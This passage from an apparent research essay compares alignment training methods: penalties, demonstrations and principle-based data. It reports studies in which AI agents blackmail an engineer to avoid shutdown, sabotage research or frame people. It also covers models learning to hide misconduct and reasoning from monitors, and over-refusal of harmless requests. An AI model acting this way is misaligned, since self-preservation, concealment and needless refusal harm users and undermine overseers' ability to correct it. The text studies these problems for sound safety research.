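Duan and colleagues' D2O showed signs of this effect on Alpaca but raised helpfulness on Phi-3-mini, so penalising harmful answers doesn't always cause it. The good examples can cause it instead, as when "I don't know" targets spread to commonsense questions in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The opposite error also occurred in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment.

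*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) reports that the neurons most important for safety overlap heavily with those most important for helpfulness, while the neurons behind reasoning are distinct. Models became less safe when the shared neurons were activated in the pattern that helpfulness training produces, and less helpful when the pattern came from safety training. On this account, safety and helpfulness trade off because they need different activity from the same neurons.

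If so, stronger penalties on harmful answers will tend to make the model somewhat less helpful unless the training data also includes harmless requests with proper answers. Such data would play the same role for refusals as the retain loss does for unlearning. These experiments don't show how often the chat models of 2026 over-refuse, because those models have had far more safety training than Alpaca. The direct way to measure over-refusal is to count refusals on harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, because a general helpfulness score doesn't separate refusals from short or dull answers.

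### How far the lesson reaches

Training can also change too narrow a range of behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic with fictional scenarios in which an AI agent comes across an unethical way to achieve its goal. In one scenario the agent can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and in others it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases.

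The team first trained the model on cases like the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had behaved well. Ordinary SFT on these had surprisingly little effect. The researchers then had the model write its responses under extra instructions about ethics and honesty, and removed those instructions before training. Duan and colleagues had used the same technique to write D2O's anchors. In the new transcripts, the model worked through its reasons for behaving well, whereas in the earlier ones it had often ignored the unethical option.

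In another dataset, the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model gave advice. These conversations involved no tools and no threat to the model, so they looked very little like the test.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Rate of misconduct on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
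| The same, with responses written under ethical instructions | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The advice data without the final rewriting of responses | 3 million | 19% |

The advice data did as well as the largest set of test-like scenarios, though it had only one twenty-eighth as much text. Most of its effect depended on Claude rewriting each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why.

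More importantly, training on scenarios like the test's did not reduce misconduct on separate automated audits, which cover a much wider range of situations. The model trained on advice had the best overall audit score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on test-like scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations very different from those scenarios it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained without them. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training is risky because it makes the test an unreliable way to detect a problem that is still there.

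The effects of training on documents also generalised. Training on texts about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though few if any of these documents concerned blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

These results don't directly test penalties, because every dataset in the table consists of responses to imitate. Kutasov and colleagues say they have used the same prompts in reinforcement learning with similar effects, but they don't separate the effect of rewards from that of penalties. The result still counts against relying on a list of prohibited cases, as Cheng proposes. Ten thousand demonstrations of how to behave in one kind of scenario taught the model little about others, and a penalised bad answer contains even less explanation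 than a demonstration does.

A related experiment suggests why models learn so narrowly from examples alone. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the documents. The alignment examples were consistent with more than one principle, and the earlier documents determined which one the model learned. A set of penalised answers is presumably consistent with at least as many principles.

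The problem persists in newer models. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Like the work by Kutasov and Li, this comes from Anthropic and mainly concerns its own models and methods. Kutasov and colleagues caution that other developers may get different results.

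Penalising visible signs of misconduct can also teach a model to hide them. Developers cannot rely on a model's written reasoning to detect this, because models can solve some problems without writing their reasoning out. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises methods that monitor a model's internal activity directly.

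### When suppression is enough

Defenders of penalties can accept most of this evidence and still argue that removal is often the wrong standard. A translation model that can drop half a clause is acceptable if it never does so. A customer service chatbot that never swears at customers works as intended, even if amplifying some of its neurons could make it swear. Kutasov and colleagues themselves consider direct training sensible for some narrow problems, such as weakness to one specific jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards).

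Removal can be undesirable. A model asked to moderate comments, for example, needs some representation of toxic language to recognise it. Removing a model's concept of harm would also remove the signal used by the detector in *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, which reads the activity of safety neurons to predict, before the model starts writing, whether its response will be harmful.

The protection that suppression gives depends on who has access to the model. When a company runs the model on its own servers, users can only send prompts, and the company can add filters and watch for repeated attempts. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can train the model further, which can recover knowledge that was hidden rather than deleted. Suppression also doesn't fully meet a person's demand to have private data deleted.

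In such cases, developers can do more than penalise the finished model. They can filter dangerous or private material out of the training data, but they must do this before training, and it may also remove useful knowledge from the same field. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes another method, which confines dual-use knowledge to particular modules of a model during training. Developers can then switch those modules off for some users and leave them on for others.

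Lee and colleagues suggest updating only the weights that produce undesired text. They hope this would eliminate those regions of the network, which DPO only learns to avoid. They did not test the idea, and it looks harder now that Yang and colleagues have found that toxicity is spread widely through the network. Combining a penalty with training on principles seems more promising for changing behaviour, since Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their different methods added up.

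### What a direct test would compare

A direct test would train several copies of one model on the same harmful prompts. One copy would be trained only to avoid bad answers, with a bounded penalty such as the NPO loss. A second would be trained only to imitate good answers, and a third would be trained on pairs of good and bad answers. The second and third copies would each need two versions, one with bare refusals and one with responses that include reasons, to separate the effect of penalties from that of explanations.

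The comparison would be fair only if all the copies behaved equally well on prompts like those in training. Otherwise, a heavier penalty could be mistaken for a better method. Researchers would then test the copies across a wide range of unfamiliar settings and count refusals of harmless requests. They would also check how highly each copy still ranks the penalised answers internally and how well the training withstands attempts to reverse it. For factual knowledge, a model trained from scratch without the material would show how a model behaves when it has never learned the facts.

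If the copy trained only on penalties did worse on the audits than every other copy, that would be evidence that a penalty needs to be paired with a good answer. If the copies trained on refusals without reasons did just as badly, the lack of reasons would be the more likely cause.
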